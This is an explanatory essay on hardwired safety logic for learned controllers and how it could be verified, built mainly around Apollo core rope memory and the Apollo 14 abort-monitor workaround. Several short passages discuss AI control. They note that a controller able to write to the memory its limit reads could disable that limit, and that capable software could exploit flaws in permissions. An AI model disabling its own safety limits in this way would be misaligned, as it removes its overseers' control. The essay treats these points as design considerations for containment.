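# Hardwired safety logic for AI controllers and what it would take to verify it

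## What it means to fix safety logic and to verify it

The Apollo Guidance Computer, which steered the Moon missions of the late 1960s and early 1970s, kept its programs in core rope memory. In this read-only memory, a wire stores a 1 where it passes through a small magnetic core and a 0 where it goes past the core. The programs were therefore fixed in the wiring, and nobody could rewrite them in flight.

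Many machines now make some of their decisions with neural networks, which people train on examples instead of programming line by line, so nobody has a readable list of what the machine will and will not do. Engineers could leave the network as it is and put the safety limits in wiring or in the pattern of a chip, where the network cannot change them, much as the Apollo engineers fixed their programs in wiring. Can engineers build limits on a learned system that way, and would those limits be any easier to check than the network? Showing that the limits can be built would not answer the second question, because engineers can hardwire a wrong rule.

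### Controllers, networks and weights

A controller is the part of a system that determines what the motors, valves or other outputs do. In engineering, "control" usually means regulating a running system so that it behaves as intended despite disturbances, often through feedback. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), a survey of research priorities in AI safety, uses the term this way. A thermostat is a simple controller that compares the room's temperature with a setting and switches the boiler on or off.

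Other controllers do a job that nobody knows how to put into words. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes a yearly contest between software tools that try to prove properties of neural networks. One test problem comes from a controller that uses images to guide an aircraft along a taxiway. Its raw input is a long list of pixel brightnesses, and no engineer can write the formula that turns them into steering.

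A neural network supplies such a formula without anyone having to write it. It consists of layers of small arithmetic units called neurons, each of which multiplies the numbers it receives by its own weights and adds up the products and a constant. In a very common design, the neuron then passes on the total if it is positive, and zero otherwise. The weights (including the constants) determine what the network does. Training starts from more or less arbitrary weights. A training program runs the network on an example, measures how far the output is from the desired one, shifts the weights slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats this many times. People choose the examples, the layers and the measure of error, but the training procedure sets the weights.

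Even a small network has many weights. The contest includes 45 networks known as ACAS Xu, which issue turn advisories to aircraft to prevent collisions. Each takes five numbers describing the state of the aircraft, passes them through 300 neurons in six layers, and produces five outputs, the smallest of which determines the advisory. Each network has about 13,000 weights, and an image classifier in the same contest has 138 million. Even in the smaller networks, no individual weight corresponds to a rule such as "never turn towards the other aircraft".

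Interlocks and monitors can both prevent a controller from causing an accident. An interlock blocks a dangerous action unless stated conditions hold. For example, a switch keeps a microwave oven from running with its door open. A monitor is a component outside the controller that checks the controller's actions, or the state of the whole system, and can intervene. Either can be hardwired or run as ordinary software on the same computer as the controller.

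### Three senses of "unmodifiable"

When engineers call a piece of logic unmodifiable, they may mean that it is physically unalterable. Rope memory fits this description, as does mask ROM, read-only memory whose contents the factory sets in the pattern of the chip. Changing the logic means making a new part and replacing the old one.

In a weaker sense, logic is fixed if people can change it only with physical access to the machine. Rewriting the memory may require moving a switch on the circuit board, or opening a locked cabinet and plugging in a programming cable. The protection then depends on the lock and the people who hold the key.

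Software permissions are the weakest form of protection. The memory can be rewritten at any time, and a program decides whose changes to accept, for instance by requiring a digital signature on every update. The protection of an FPGA, a chip whose logic circuits engineers configure after manufacture, depends on who can reach its configuration port rather than on the type of chip. It falls under physical access if the port is behind a locked door, but depends on permissions if the port can be reached over a network.

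Ordinary electronics contain all of these. The US standards agency NIST describes firmware, the low-level software that drives a device's hardware, as present in almost all electronic devices and often permanently installed, so that it cannot be changed. For firmware that can change, NIST's *Platform Firmware Resiliency Guidelines* (Regenscheid, 2018) describes mechanisms for protecting a computer against unauthorized changes, detecting those that occur, and recovering from them. Detection and recovery are needed because permissions can fail.

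The difference matters more when the system being restrained is a capable program. Software that can write code and runs on the same machine as its own safety limits may find a flaw in the permission system, but it has no comparable way to move a wire. Protection that relies on physical access falls in between, since a person can be careless with a key or be talked into using it. The drawback of permanent logic is that an error found after manufacture stays in the machine until somebody replaces the part.

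### An interlock with eight cases

In a simple example, a neural network chooses the movements of a robot arm in a cage. An interlock on the motor's power supply has three yes/no inputs: whether someone has pressed the emergency stop, whether the cage door is closed, and whether a technician is squeezing a hand-held enabling switch, which permits work on the arm with the door open. The interlock allows the motor to have power if the stop is released and either the door is closed or the technician is squeezing the switch. The three inputs give 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 cases.

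| Emergency stop | Cage door | Enabling switch | Motor power |
|---|---|---|---|
| released | open | not held | off |
| released | open | held | on |
| released | closed | not held | on |
| released | closed | held | on |
| pressed | open | not held | off |
| pressed | open | held | off |
| pressed | closed | not held | off |
| pressed | closed | held | off |

A specification is an exact statement of what a system must or must not do, such as "The motor never has power while the emergency stop is pressed." The last four rows of the table show that the design meets this specification. Formal verification is a mathematical proof that a design meets its specification for every allowed input. The table covers all eight possible cases, so reading it is such a proof. Testing a few typical situations would not prove this, even if the motor behaved well in all of them.

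In AI, "specification" is also used more loosely. Some developers publish documents called model specifications or constitutions, which describe in prose how a model should behave. The Singapore AI Safety Institute counts publishing them as an emerging best practice. Turning a sentence such as "avoid serious harm" into a statement that could be proved would take a good deal of work.

### Five questions inside "verify"

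Dstl's *Assurance of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems*, a guide from the British defence ministry's science laboratory, defines verification as checking against a specification, or asking "did we build the thing right?" For a hardwired device, that question has several parts, which different people answer using different equipment. In everyday speech, "the system is verified" also tends to cover two further questions that fall outside this definition.

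Suppose the maker of the robot cage stores the interlock's table in a read-only memory, one bit per row, with 1 for on. The intended contents are 01110000. A *content check* tests whether the stored bits are the intended ones. In this case, someone reads out the memory and compares its eight bits with those digits. Content checks can also detect unauthorized changes to firmware. They work equally well on the weights of a neural network, because they compare numbers without interpreting them. A content check can confirm that a machine contains exactly the network its maker trained, but it can't show what that network will do.

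Even if the eight bits are correct, the physical circuit may not match its design. A *fabrication check* tests whether it does. For the interlock, this might mean examining the chip under a microscope for an extra connection that powers the motor regardless of what the memory holds. Reading out the memory would not reveal such a connection.

A *design proof* formally verifies that the logic meets its specification, as the last four rows of the table do for the emergency stop. It applies only to the design on paper, so it would be just as valid if the factory had never built the interlock, or had built it badly.

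*Validation* means judging whether the specification captures the safety that is wanted. Row two of the table lets the motor run with the door open while a technician holds the switch. A second technician may be standing behind the arm, out of the first one's sight. The rule also doesn't limit speed, so the arm may move as fast with people in the cage as without them. The interlock can pass every test described so far and still allow an injury. Proving that it meets this specification won't reveal the problem, so somebody has to think about how people work around robots. The *Singapore Consensus* separates validation from verification. It asks developers first to specify the properties they want, then to validate that those properties are desirable, and only after designing the system to verify that it has them.

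The last question is whether the system has *complete mediation*, meaning that every dangerous action must pass through the safety logic. If a laptop can start the motor directly through a service port, it bypasses the interlock. The term comes from computer security, where it requires a check on every access, including during start-up, recovery, shutdown and maintenance, when engineers like to have a way around the checks. Nobody can establish complete mediation by studying the interlock alone, because any route around it would be elsewhere in the machine.

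Designers of secure computers have long had similar requirements for the component that enforces access rules: it must check every access, resist tampering, and be small enough for people to analyse completely. Hardwiring helps prevent tampering. It also means that a check of the logic's contents stays valid, because nobody can change the bits afterwards. But the designer still has to keep the logic small, as with software, and put it where nothing can bypass it.

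### Large numbers of inputs

Hardwired logic looks easy to verify because its eight-row table is small. A network that takes an image as input seems impossible to verify by checking every case. A 28 by 28 greyscale image has 784 pixels, each with 256 possible grey levels, so there are 256^784 possible images. That number has 1,889 digits, so no computer could check them all.

Listing every case becomes impractical much sooner than that, though, even with ordinary logic. An interlock with 64 yes/no inputs has 2^64 cases, about 18 billion billion, and a computer checking a billion of them each second would need more than 580 years. But a proof can cover half of these cases in one step. If the output passes through a final switch that the emergency stop holds open, the motor has no power while the stop is pressed, whatever the other 63 inputs are.

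Proof tools for neural networks also work on whole sets of inputs at once. If a neuron computes 2*a* − *b*, with *a* between 0.4 and 0.6 and *b* between 0.1 and 0.3, its smallest possible output is 2 × 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.5 and its largest is 2 × 0.6 − 0.1 = 1.1. If the specification requires a positive output, the lower bound is enough to prove this for all of the infinitely many inputs in those ranges. A tool can compute such ranges layer by layer until it has bounds on the network's output.

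The ranges tend to be too wide. Suppose two neurons both pass on the same number *x*, somewhere from 0.4 to 0.6, and the next neuron subtracts one from the other. The true answer is always 0, but a tool that keeps only the two ranges, and not the fact that both neurons carry the same number, gets a range from −0.2 to 0.2. If the specification requires a result below 0.15, that range is too wide to prove it. The tool can then split the problem into two cases, with *x* from 0.4 to 0.5 in one and from 0.5 to 0.6 in the other. Each case gives a range from −0.1 to 0.1, which proves that the requirement holds. The tool that won the 2025 contest combines a more refined way of computing bounds with splitting of this general kind. But every split adds subproblems, and on a hard question they can multiply until time runs out. Checks of the ACAS Xu networks originally took from seconds to days, and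 some never finished; the 2025 contest allowed 116 seconds for each.

One of the contest's networks classifies handwritten digits in 28 by 28 images. It has 784 inputs, one for each pixel, and 575,000 weights. The task is to prove that the network misclassifies no image in a given set. The tools can attempt this without listing the images in the set, so the number of possible images, 256^784, does not by itself prevent a proof.

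An image classifier is also harder to specify than the interlock. Someone can state the right answer for every input to the interlock, but nobody can state which of the 256^784 possible images are sevens, because a rule that did so would be the formula the network was supposed to replace. Proofs about image classifiers therefore usually start from a picture that a person has labelled and show that small changes to it do not change the answer. They do not establish what the network does with pictures unlike these.

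A network that drives a machine is also hard to verify because the specification that matters may concern the world rather than the network's output. To prove that a car keeps a safe distance over some period, a tool has to combine the network with equations for how the car moves. Some of the contest's tools can do this, which Kaulen and colleagues call closed-loop verification. The proof holds for the car described by the equations, and validation is again needed to check whether a real car on a wet road moves that way.

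Kaulen and colleagues still call neural network verification an open problem, and the Singapore AI Safety Institute judges that current methods cannot give strong assurance about how the most advanced AI systems behave. But the institute also says formal verification might prove specific safety properties of some things, including measures for containing an AI system. An interlock is one such measure. The proof about the emergency stop depends on the eight rows of its table, so it stays valid whichever network chooses the arm's movements.

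## Apollo's core rope memory: how the wiring was made and checked

Anyone can compare the robot interlock's eight stored bits with the intended ones in a few seconds. The fixed memory of an Apollo Guidance Computer held 589,824 bits (36,864 words of 16 bits each), which factory workers stored by threading wires through or past the cores by hand. MIT, which designed the computer, and Raytheon, which built it, needed to know whether each wire was in the right place and whether it still worked during flight.

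The computer also had 2,048 words of erasable memory for numbers that change during a flight, such as the spacecraft's position. Each magnetic core in this memory stored one bit, whereas each core in a rope stored 192. Hall (1972) cites an estimate in *MIT's Role in Project Apollo* that erasable memory would have held only about 9,000 words in the space the ropes occupied. The designers chose rope mainly because it was compact and reliable.

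### Reading a word

A core is a small ring of magnetic material. A strong enough current in a wire through the ring magnetizes the ring clockwise or anticlockwise, depending on the current's direction, and the ring stays that way when the current stops. When a core's magnetization flips, it induces a brief voltage in every other wire that runs through the core and almost none in wires that go past it. To read a rope, the computer flips a core and detects which wires produce a pulse.

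The computer must flip only one core at a time, but the set current, which does the flipping, runs through a group of 128 cores. The computer therefore sends opposing currents through other wires, called inhibit lines, which cancel the set current in every core they pass through.

An example with four cores, at addresses 00, 01, 10 and 11, shows how this selects one. To read core 10, the computer drives one inhibit line that threads the cores whose address starts with 0, and another that threads the cores whose address ends in 1. Together they inhibit every core except 10. The third inhibit line in the table threads the cores with an even number of 1s in their address.

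| Core | Line for "starts with 0" | Line for "ends in 1" | Line for "even number of 1s" | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | opposing current | none | opposing current | stays still |
| 01 | opposing current | opposing current | none | stays still |
| 10 | none | none | none | flips |
| 11 | none | opposing current | opposing current | stays still |

The real ropes had a pair of inhibit lines for each of seven address digits, enough to pick one core out of 2^7 = 128. They also had an eighth pair for parity, which is whether the address has an even or odd number of 1s. In the table, the third line serves this purpose and raises the number of opposing currents in cores 00 and 11 from one to two. Every core that should not switch receives at least two opposing currents, because addresses that differ in only one digit also differ in parity. Each current can then be smaller.

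After the chosen core flips, the computer switches off the inhibit currents and sends a reset current through all the cores. Only the chosen core flips back. The computers that flew to the Moon took their reading from this second flip, when there was less electrical noise.

The pulses appeared on the sense wires, which carried the program. Each of the six rope modules had 512 cores and 192 sense wires, and every sense wire ran through or past every core in its module. Each word used 16 sense wires, so each core stored 12 words. Diodes in the modules connected only the 16 wires of the requested word to 16 amplifiers, each of which turned a strong pulse into a 1 and anything weaker into a 0. Six modules of 512 cores, with 12 words per core, give the total of 36,864 words. Fifteen bits of each word held an instruction or a number, and the sixteenth helped detect errors.

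The program's bits were therefore permanent, but reading them depended on electronics that could fail. Hall describes the memory as indestructible except by physical destruction or the failure of a diode.

### From program to wire

MIT wrote the Guidance Systems Operations Plan, which set out what each mission's programs had to do, and tested the programs against it before releasing them for manufacture. An assembler translated the programs' instructions into binary words, which MIT put on a master magnetic tape that specified the path of every sense wire in each of the six modules. Two punched plastic tapes were made from the master, one for the machine that guided the weaving and one for the machine that tested the result.

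Workers threaded the rope by hand with the help of a weaving machine. The machine read a tape and moved the rope until the next core that needed a 1 lay behind a small opening, and a worker pushed a needle through. The opening then moved down, pulling the wire around a nylon pin and out of the way. In a 1965 film, InfiniteMIT's *MIT Science Reporter—"Computer for Apollo"*, a presenter demonstrates a needle that holds about 20 feet of wire. Earlier, workers had found the right cores themselves, which was slow and led to mistakes. Raytheon recruited many of these workers, most of them women, from the textile industry and a watch company near its factory in Waltham, Massachusetts. A module contained about half a mile of wire, took about eight weeks to wire and cost $15,000.

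A test machine then read the module and compared its contents with the second punched tape. This checked all 98,304 bits. It also partly checked the fabrication, because the path of the wires determines the bits stored in a rope. If the module gives a 1 where the tape has a 0, a wire runs through a core that it should have bypassed. On a modern chip, by contrast, inspectors need special imaging even to see the wiring. A correct readout from a rope module still can't reveal a damaged wire that has not broken yet, or a solder joint that vibration will later pull apart.

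The comparison also could not catch an error on the master tape, because both punched tapes came from that master and the faulty rope would have matched the test data. Staff therefore also made bit-by-bit comparisons when they produced the master tape and again when they produced the weaving tape from it. Each block of memory also had a known sum that they could check against the assembler's output at any stage.

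The factory set the cores in epoxy to protect them in flight. Changing even one instruction meant building at least one new module, so MIT had to finish a program months before its flight. Hall considered this a benefit, calling it "an effective management tool for the control of software changes" and another incentive to remove errors. Hall also lists disadvantages, which are the delay and the need to keep a rope factory running until the last mission's programs were complete. For development, the engineers used a rewritable memory that plugged in where the ropes would go. Programs ran on it as they would on ropes, and the engineers could change them in minutes instead of weeks.

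The computer would run whatever was in its rope slots, as the rewritable memory shows. Nobody could alter a finished module, but anyone with access to the computer could replace it. The designers had made this easier by rearranging the machine so that people could change the ropes from outside, according to AC Electronics' *Apollo Block II and LEM Computer Design Review* (1966), a study that NASA requested from one of its contractors. After launch, the crew had only the modules on board. When an abort switch proved faulty on Apollo 14, engineers had to find a remedy without changing the ropes' wiring.

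### Checks in flight

The sixteenth bit of every word was a parity bit. The assembler chose it so that the total number of 1s in the word was odd. A word with four 1s among its fifteen data bits got a parity bit of 1, and a word with five got a 0. Whenever the computer fetched a word from the ropes, a circuit checked that the number of 1s was odd. If it was even, the computer stopped its current work, lit a restart lamp and restarted its software from a fixed address.

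The check detects any single wrong bit. It also detects a complete failure to read, because if no pulse reaches any amplifier, the word is all 0s and the number of 1s is zero, which is even. It misses two wrong bits in the same word, because they leave the number of 1s odd. It covers only the words that the computer fetches.

A routine called ROPECHK checked the fixed memory, which consisted of 36 banks of 1,024 words. It added up the words in each bank, from the lowest address to the highest one in use, and tested whether the total was plus or minus the bank's number. Smally (1966), in *Block II AGC Self-Check and Show-Banksum*, describes ROPECHK as part of a larger self-test that the computer could run whenever it had nothing more urgent to do, if an operator had switched the test on from the keyboard.

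The words in a bank don't normally add up to the bank's number, so MIT added one extra word at the end of each bank to force that total. If the other words in bank 27 add up to 1,000, the extra word is −973 and the total is 27. The engineers wrote numbers in base eight, where 27 is 33, so this bank's total should be 00033 or 77744, which is how the computer represented −27. The computer made a number negative by flipping all its bits, which in base eight replaces each digit with 7 minus that digit. Because each bank had a different target, the routine could also detect if the computer was reading the wrong bank.

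Each sense wire carried one bit for each of 512 words. If a wire broke, the computer read a 0 wherever that bit should have been a 1. Each affected word then had an even number of 1s, so the parity circuit caught the fault as soon as the computer fetched one of them. But if those words belonged to an emergency routine, the computer might not fetch them until there was an emergency. ROPECHK could find the fault earlier because it read every bank and added up the words in each. A wrong total turned on an alarm light and produced an error code. ROPECHK also caught most of the double errors that parity missed, because two wrong bits in a word usually changed the total.

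ROPECHK was stored in the ropes, so a serious fault in reading them could stop it from running properly. The parity circuit was separate hardware and might still catch the fault. The self-test also took up space. As the mission programs grew, MIT removed the extensive tests of multiplication and division, and later the tests of the computer's control signals and display. Hall does not list the memory check among the parts removed.

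A related routine, SHOW-BANKSUM, displayed each bank's number, total and extra word on the computer's panel. Smally expected people to use it mainly to restore their confidence in the computer and confirm that it held the right modules for the mission. Two missions' programs were very unlikely to have the same extra word in every bank, so the routine protected against a mix-up. It did not protect against sabotage, because a saboteur could have matched all the displayed numbers by adjusting one otherwise unused word in each bank.

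### Two swapped words

A program might load the number zero and then store it in a certain place. If the two instruction words are in the rope in reverse order, the computer stores whatever number it was already holding and then loads zero. This changes what the program does, but each word still has the correct parity bit, and the sum stays the same because the order of addition doesn't matter.

The order of the words can affect the total when it overflows. The largest number that fits in a word is 16,383. When the running total exceeds this, ROPECHK in effect subtracts 16,383 and continues, and it does the reverse at the negative end. Starting from 16,000, adding 500 and then −200 gives −83, while adding −200 and then 500 gives 16,300. ROPECHK would therefore detect some swaps near the end of a bank. After swaps elsewhere, later words tend to make the two totals equal again. If the next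 word in this example is 1,000, both totals become 917.

The sum can miss other errors besides swapped words, because the routine reduces a bank's 15,360 data bits to a single number. A bank filled with random words of correct parity would produce the right total about once in 16,000 times. That makes the sum a good check against random faults, but a correct total doesn't establish that the bank holds the intended program.

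A mistake in preparing the tapes could swap two complete words, which a broken wire would not do. If the mistake affected only the weaving tape, the factory's test machine would find it by comparing the finished rope with the test tape. If it was already on the master tape, somebody would have to compare the master with the assembler's output. Only a word-by-word comparison with a correct copy can be relied on to catch the swap. The factory had such a copy, but the spacecraft did not, because a second copy of the program would have needed another 36,864 words of memory.

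### Damage after manufacture

Because the program was made of wire, no power failure or software error could change a 1 into a 0, though this does not prove that the program could never be silently corrupted. When lightning struck Apollo 12 shortly after launch, the computer's voltage failed several times, but the computer restarted successfully with its programs still in the ropes.

But the computer acts on the words it reads, and these could be wrong even if nobody had rewritten them. Smally explains that MIT's ROPECHK routine was meant to make sure that no sense or inhibit line had "become shorted or opened", which implies that the wires could fail after leaving the factory.

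To address this risk, the review by AC Electronics recommended shaking each rope module and changing its temperature while monitoring the windings for breaks. It judged the existing factory tests incomplete and warned that the flight ropes would probably experience vibration for the first time at lift-off. It also called the rope memory "notoriously noisy". The strength and timing of the currents differed from one computer to the next, so a module that read out correctly when tested alone at the factory might not work reliably in a particular computer. MIT disputed many of the review's findings in a reply printed with it, and pointed out that schedule, weight and volume had limited the design.

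Because rope storage was permanent, some errors could be corrected by reading the rope again. If noise disturbed one reading, the correct word was still there. AC Electronics suggested two or three further attempts before treating a parity error as a failure. Errors in erasable memory were more dangerous, because the computer could write the wrong word back with a new parity bit that made it look correct. Yet the computer restarted after a parity error in either kind of memory.

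Most rope faults would have caused a restart, which lit a lamp the crew could see. But the same lamp came on for seven different conditions, including a voltage failure, and didn't show which had occurred. According to the review, engineers treated single restarts casually and didn't normally look for the cause, so a memory fault might go unrecognized. MIT later designed a plug-in module that recorded the cause of a restart.

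### The program itself

All these checks compare the ropes with the program that MIT released, so a rope that passes them all still contains any mistakes in that program.

MIT tested for such mistakes, largely on simulators. AC Electronics doubted that this testing could cover the worst cases. Signals from the rest of the spacecraft interrupted the computer at unrelated times, so nobody could be sure that a simulation had included their most demanding combination. Some equipment could send a pulse as often as every 13 memory cycles, and each pulse took a cycle from the program. The review called for an immediate timing analysis that included these pulses.

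Such pulses caused trouble during the first Moon landing, in 1969. The specification for the rendezvous radar required two power supplies to run at the same frequency but did not specify their relative voltages. Recent experiments by Mike Stewart, who restores Apollo computers, show that a voltage difference is enough to produce the disturbance seen in Apollo 11's data. The disturbance appears to have taken up so much of the computer's time that it could not finish all its work. The computer raised alarms and restarted, keeping only the tasks that the programmers had marked as essential, and the landing continued. The omission was in the specification itself, so finding it was a task for validation.

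The programs also contained ordinary coding errors. *A bug on the dark side of the Moon* (Garner, 2026) reports one in the code that adjusts the spacecraft's gyroscopes. The program marks the gyroscopes as busy before an adjustment, so that no other routine uses them, and removes the mark afterward. If an astronaut clamps the gyroscope platform during an adjustment, the program exits by a different path that doesn't remove the mark. That path is missing two instructions, one to load zero and one to store it.

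Garner's team found the error using Claude, Anthropic's AI model, and Allium, a language for describing what software should do. They turned 130,000 lines of Apollo code into 12,500 lines of specification. Under one rule, an adjustment marks the gyroscopes as busy, which implied that something must later free them. Claude then followed each path through the code and found the one path that never freed them. This did not prove the design correct, because the team had derived the specification from the code itself, and a mistake in the code could have passed into it. Garner found no published formal verification of the flight programs.

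The error was not very dangerous. Garner first imagined it leaving an astronaut alone behind the Moon with an unresponsive guidance system, but withdrew this scenario after Stewart pointed out that starting another major program would clear the mark. In the rare cases where the mark stayed, waiting tasks would pile up until the computer raised an alarm. The Apollo engineers had also found the error themselves before Apollo 14 flew in 1971. The mission still flew with the error in its ropes, but the program notes included a recovery procedure.

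## Apollo 14: switching off a safety function without changing the wiring

Early on February 5, 1971, Alan Shepard and Edgar Mitchell were orbiting the Moon in Apollo 14's lunar module before their landing. Flight controllers on Earth noticed a bit in the module's computer data indicating that somebody had pressed the abort button, though nobody had. The signal disappeared when the astronauts tapped the panel near the button, then returned. According to NASA's *Apollo 14 Mission Report* (1971), a malfunction had delivered an abort command to the computer.

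If something went badly wrong during the landing, the astronauts could press the button to make the computer break off the descent and fly back to a safe orbit. The computer ignored the button's signal while the lunar module was circling the Moon, but would have acted on it during the descent. At MIT, Don Eyles had programmed most of the landing software, including the code that monitored the button. He recalls in *In Their Own Words* that the astronauts would have been safe but the mission ruined.

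That code was in rope memory, so changing it would have required a new module. The descent was due to begin in about four hours, far too soon for the factory to make one.

### The abort monitor

*Masking the Abort Discrete* (Fjeld, 2009) describes the routine that monitored the abort buttons. It ran every quarter of a second and first checked LETABORT, a one-bit flag that was set when the computer was allowed to start an abort. If the flag was set, the routine responded to either of two buttons. ABORT started program 70, which flew the craft back to orbit on the descent engine. ABORT STAGE started program 71, which used the upper half of the craft and its ascent engine.

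The routine also checked a register called MODEREG, which held the number of the running program, to avoid starting an abort program when one was already running. The computer began an abort only if LETABORT was set, an abort signal was present, and MODEREG did not contain an abort program's number. During the first phase of a normal landing, MODEREG contained 63.

The instructions for these checks were in fixed memory. LETABORT and MODEREG had to change during the flight, so they were in erasable memory, which the astronauts could overwrite from the computer's keyboard.

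### Finding a way around the monitor

Eyles worked from a printed listing of the exact program on board. Because the ropes were permanent, the listing reliably showed what the computer would do. Virtual AGC (2019), a project that preserves Apollo software, has since reconstructed this program from related versions. In the reconstruction, the extra word at the end of each memory bank matches the one on NASA's drawing.

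The simplest remedy was to clear the LETABORT flag, but the ignition routine, which was also in the ropes, set it automatically 0.2 seconds after the engine started. The crew would have had to clear it after ignition with a 17-keystroke command, and a false signal before they finished would still have ended the landing.

*LM Hybrid Simulator Support of The Apollo 14 Mission* (Drake, 1971) records that engineers at MIT and NASA proposed five remedies and tried three of them on MIT's simulator, which connected a real Apollo computer to a simulated spacecraft. Clearing the flag after ignition worked as predicted but left those few seconds unprotected. MIT then suggested putting 71 in MODEREG before ignition, so that the monitor would behave as if an abort were already under way.

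In the first simulation of this remedy, the abort button had no effect, but the lunar module crashed. Other routines also read MODEREG, and the wrong number in it kept the computer from starting the calculations that steer the descent, so the craft stayed in its initial attitude until it hit the Moon. The engineers added a command to start the steering, and the next simulation succeeded. They also tested moving the throttle two seconds early and restarting the software partway through the procedure. The tests ended about 20 minutes before the real descent began.

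### The repair, step by step

1. After the lunar module had turned to the right attitude for the burn, Mitchell entered 71 in MODEREG. Program 63 was still in control, but the monitor now ignored the buttons.
2. The engine started, and the ignition routine set LETABORT as usual. With 71 in MODEREG, this did no harm.
3. The engine ran at low thrust for 26 seconds while the computer lined up the thrust. The ignition routine would normally have opened the throttle fully at that point, but only if MODEREG contained 63. Shepard pushed the throttle up by hand, two seconds late.
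4. Mitchell set ZOOMFLAG, the flag that permitted the descent guidance to take over. The ignition routine would have set this too if it had found 63 in MODEREG. This was the step missing from the simulation that crashed.
5. Mitchell cleared LETABORT, about a minute after ignition. The monitor would now ignore the buttons whatever number was in MODEREG.
6. Mitchell put 63 back in MODEREG, because the routine that used the landing radar needed it.
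7. Shepard moved the throttle to minimum, which let the guidance program control the engine.

The sixth step concerned the computer's altitude estimate. When the radar measured a different altitude, the computer corrected its estimate by part of the difference. That share was zero at 50,000 feet and rose to 35% by 10,000 feet. Without 63 in MODEREG, the computer would have applied the full 35% even at high altitude. *Tales from the Lunar Module Guidance Computer* (Eyles, 2004) gives a difference of about 2,900 feet for Apollo 11. A 35% correction would have changed that estimate by about 1,000 feet at once, and the guidance program would have reacted to the jump.

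The next table shows how the monitor would have treated an abort signal at each stage.

| Stage | LETABORT | MODEREG | Would an abort signal start an abort? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal landing, after ignition | set | 63 | yes |
| Repair, before ignition | clear | 71 | no |
| Repair, after ignition | set | 71 | no |
| LETABORT cleared | clear | 71 | no |
| MODEREG restored | clear | 63 | no |
| Aborts allowed again | set | 63 | yes |

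To allow aborts again, Mitchell would have entered Verb 25, Noun 7, then 105, 400 and 1, which is the command from the fifth step with a different last digit. The number 105 was the address of the word that contained the flag. The number 400 is in base eight and equals 100000000 in binary, which selects the ninth bit. The last digit set that bit if it was 1 and cleared it if it was 0.

One wrong digit could therefore reverse a command. Drake's memo, typed twelve days later, gives 0 as the last digit of the command for ZOOMFLAG, which would have cleared the flag instead of setting it. This is probably an error in the memo, since the cockpit transcript that Fjeld reproduces has Mitchell entering 1.

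The landing radar had a problem later in the descent. Fjeld traces it to a bit that had switched 38 seconds before the crew entered the first command for masking the abort signal, so the repair did not cause it.

### Correct logic with a false input

None of the checks on the ropes could have revealed the faulty button. The most likely cause was a loose piece of metal inside the sealed switch. NASA later X-rayed and cut open similar switches and found metal slivers up to 0.03 inches long in several of them.

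The button had several sets of contacts, and only the set connected to the main computer was giving the false signal. Data from the engine controls and a separate backup computer showed no abort command. People on the ground could compare these readings and conclude that the button was faulty. The routine in the ropes could not make this comparison because it read only one set of contacts.

NASA rewired several other switches of the same type after the flight. The engine-stop button had worked if either of two sets of contacts closed. After the change, both had to close, so one sliver could no longer shut the engine down, but a real command would fail if either set stayed open. That kind of failure had also happened, in another spacecraft, where rust kept a switch from making contact. For the engine-start switch, NASA therefore combined four contacts, some in series and some in parallel.

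Suppose each contact has a 1 in 1,000 chance of closing falsely and the same chance of failing to close, and that the faults are independent. Two contacts in series produce a false command once in a million times, but they block a real command about twice in 1,000. Connecting two such pairs in parallel makes the chance of a false command about 2 in a million and the chance of blocking a real one about 4 in a million. The logic that receives the signal is the same in every case, so the improvement comes entirely from the switch.

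A safety routine can also act wrongly on a correct reading. On Apollo 5, an uncrewed test flight in 1968, one routine shut down the engine if it had not produced enough thrust within a set time. Eyles explains that engineers suspected a leaky valve and decided shortly before the flight to let fuel into the pipes later than usual. The fuel had further to travel, so the engine built up thrust slowly and the routine stopped it. The programmers could easily have allowed more time, "but nobody told us". The time limit was wrong for the new procedure, and a proof of the routine's logic would not have exposed that.

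### Fixed instructions and rewritable data

The monitor would have suited a design proof because its three yes/no conditions give eight cases, as with the robot interlock, and only one should start an abort. The proof would have remained valid throughout Apollo 14's landing, since the monitor met its specification by ignoring the buttons while MODEREG held 71.

The crew normally wanted a simpler guarantee, that pressing the button during the descent would make the spacecraft abort. The proof gives that guarantee only if LETABORT is set during the descent and MODEREG contains the number of the program that is really running. Both values are in erasable memory, so a proof that included these assumptions would have to cover every routine that could write to those two places, as well as the keyboard, through which a person could enter any number. Reading out the ropes would not help, because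 their contents were correct before, during and after the repair.

The designers could not have made everything permanent, because the monitor had to ignore the buttons in orbit and respond to them during a landing, so it needed some information that changed. A wire from the engine could have supplied this information instead of a flag in memory, and nobody could have overwritten its signal from the keyboard. But the monitor would then have depended on another sensor, which could fail as the button did.

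After Apollo 14, MIT made further use of erasable memory. Eyles describes "erasable memory programs", short pieces of code that could go into unused parts of that memory to deal with certain malfunctions. The computer could therefore run instructions that were not woven into its permanent ropes. A similar question arises for language models with weights fixed in silicon, which is whether those weights still limit what the model can do if its makers add small rewritable parts, called adapters.

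### A disabled safeguard and a saved landing

The astronauts disabled the abort safety function with 61 keystrokes and a few movements of the throttle, without changing any wiring in the rope memory. They needed no special equipment, only the keyboard and instructions from someone who had read the program, so the function was no better protected than the keyboard.

Being able to change the flag and the register also saved the landing. If they had been as permanent as the instructions, the crew would have had to give up, or begin the descent and hope that the sliver stayed clear of the contacts. Apollo 13 had already failed to land, and Eyles recalls that many people feared a second failure would end the project. The crew could still abort by setting LETABORT again or by using the backup computer, which still received its own signal from the button.

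Both descriptions are accurate, and which matters more depends on what the safeguard is meant to restrain. The abort monitor protected a cooperative crew from an emergency, so it made sense to let the crew overrule it when it malfunctioned. A limit on a learned controller is meant to restrain the controller itself. If the controller can write to the memory that the limit reads, it can switch the limit off, as Mitchell did with the abort monitor. A designer who wants people to keep that ability has to let them write to the memory while preventing the controller from doing so.

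NASA decided to keep the opening and make it easier to use. *Impact of PCR 1107 (Abort Bit Backup) on Apollo 15 Abort Procedures* (Schulenberg and Weissman, 1971) describes a new word in erasable memory. Setting one bit of it made the main computer ignore both abort buttons, as Apollo 14's long series of keystrokes had done. To abort with the bit set, the crew would press the button and then select the abort program from the keyboard, which would take at least four or five seconds, compared with about 0.3 seconds when the monitor was working. In simulations of aborts with the ascent engine, the two MIT engineers left the landing program running for 30 seconds after the button was pressed. The craft used more fuel than normal but stayed under control.

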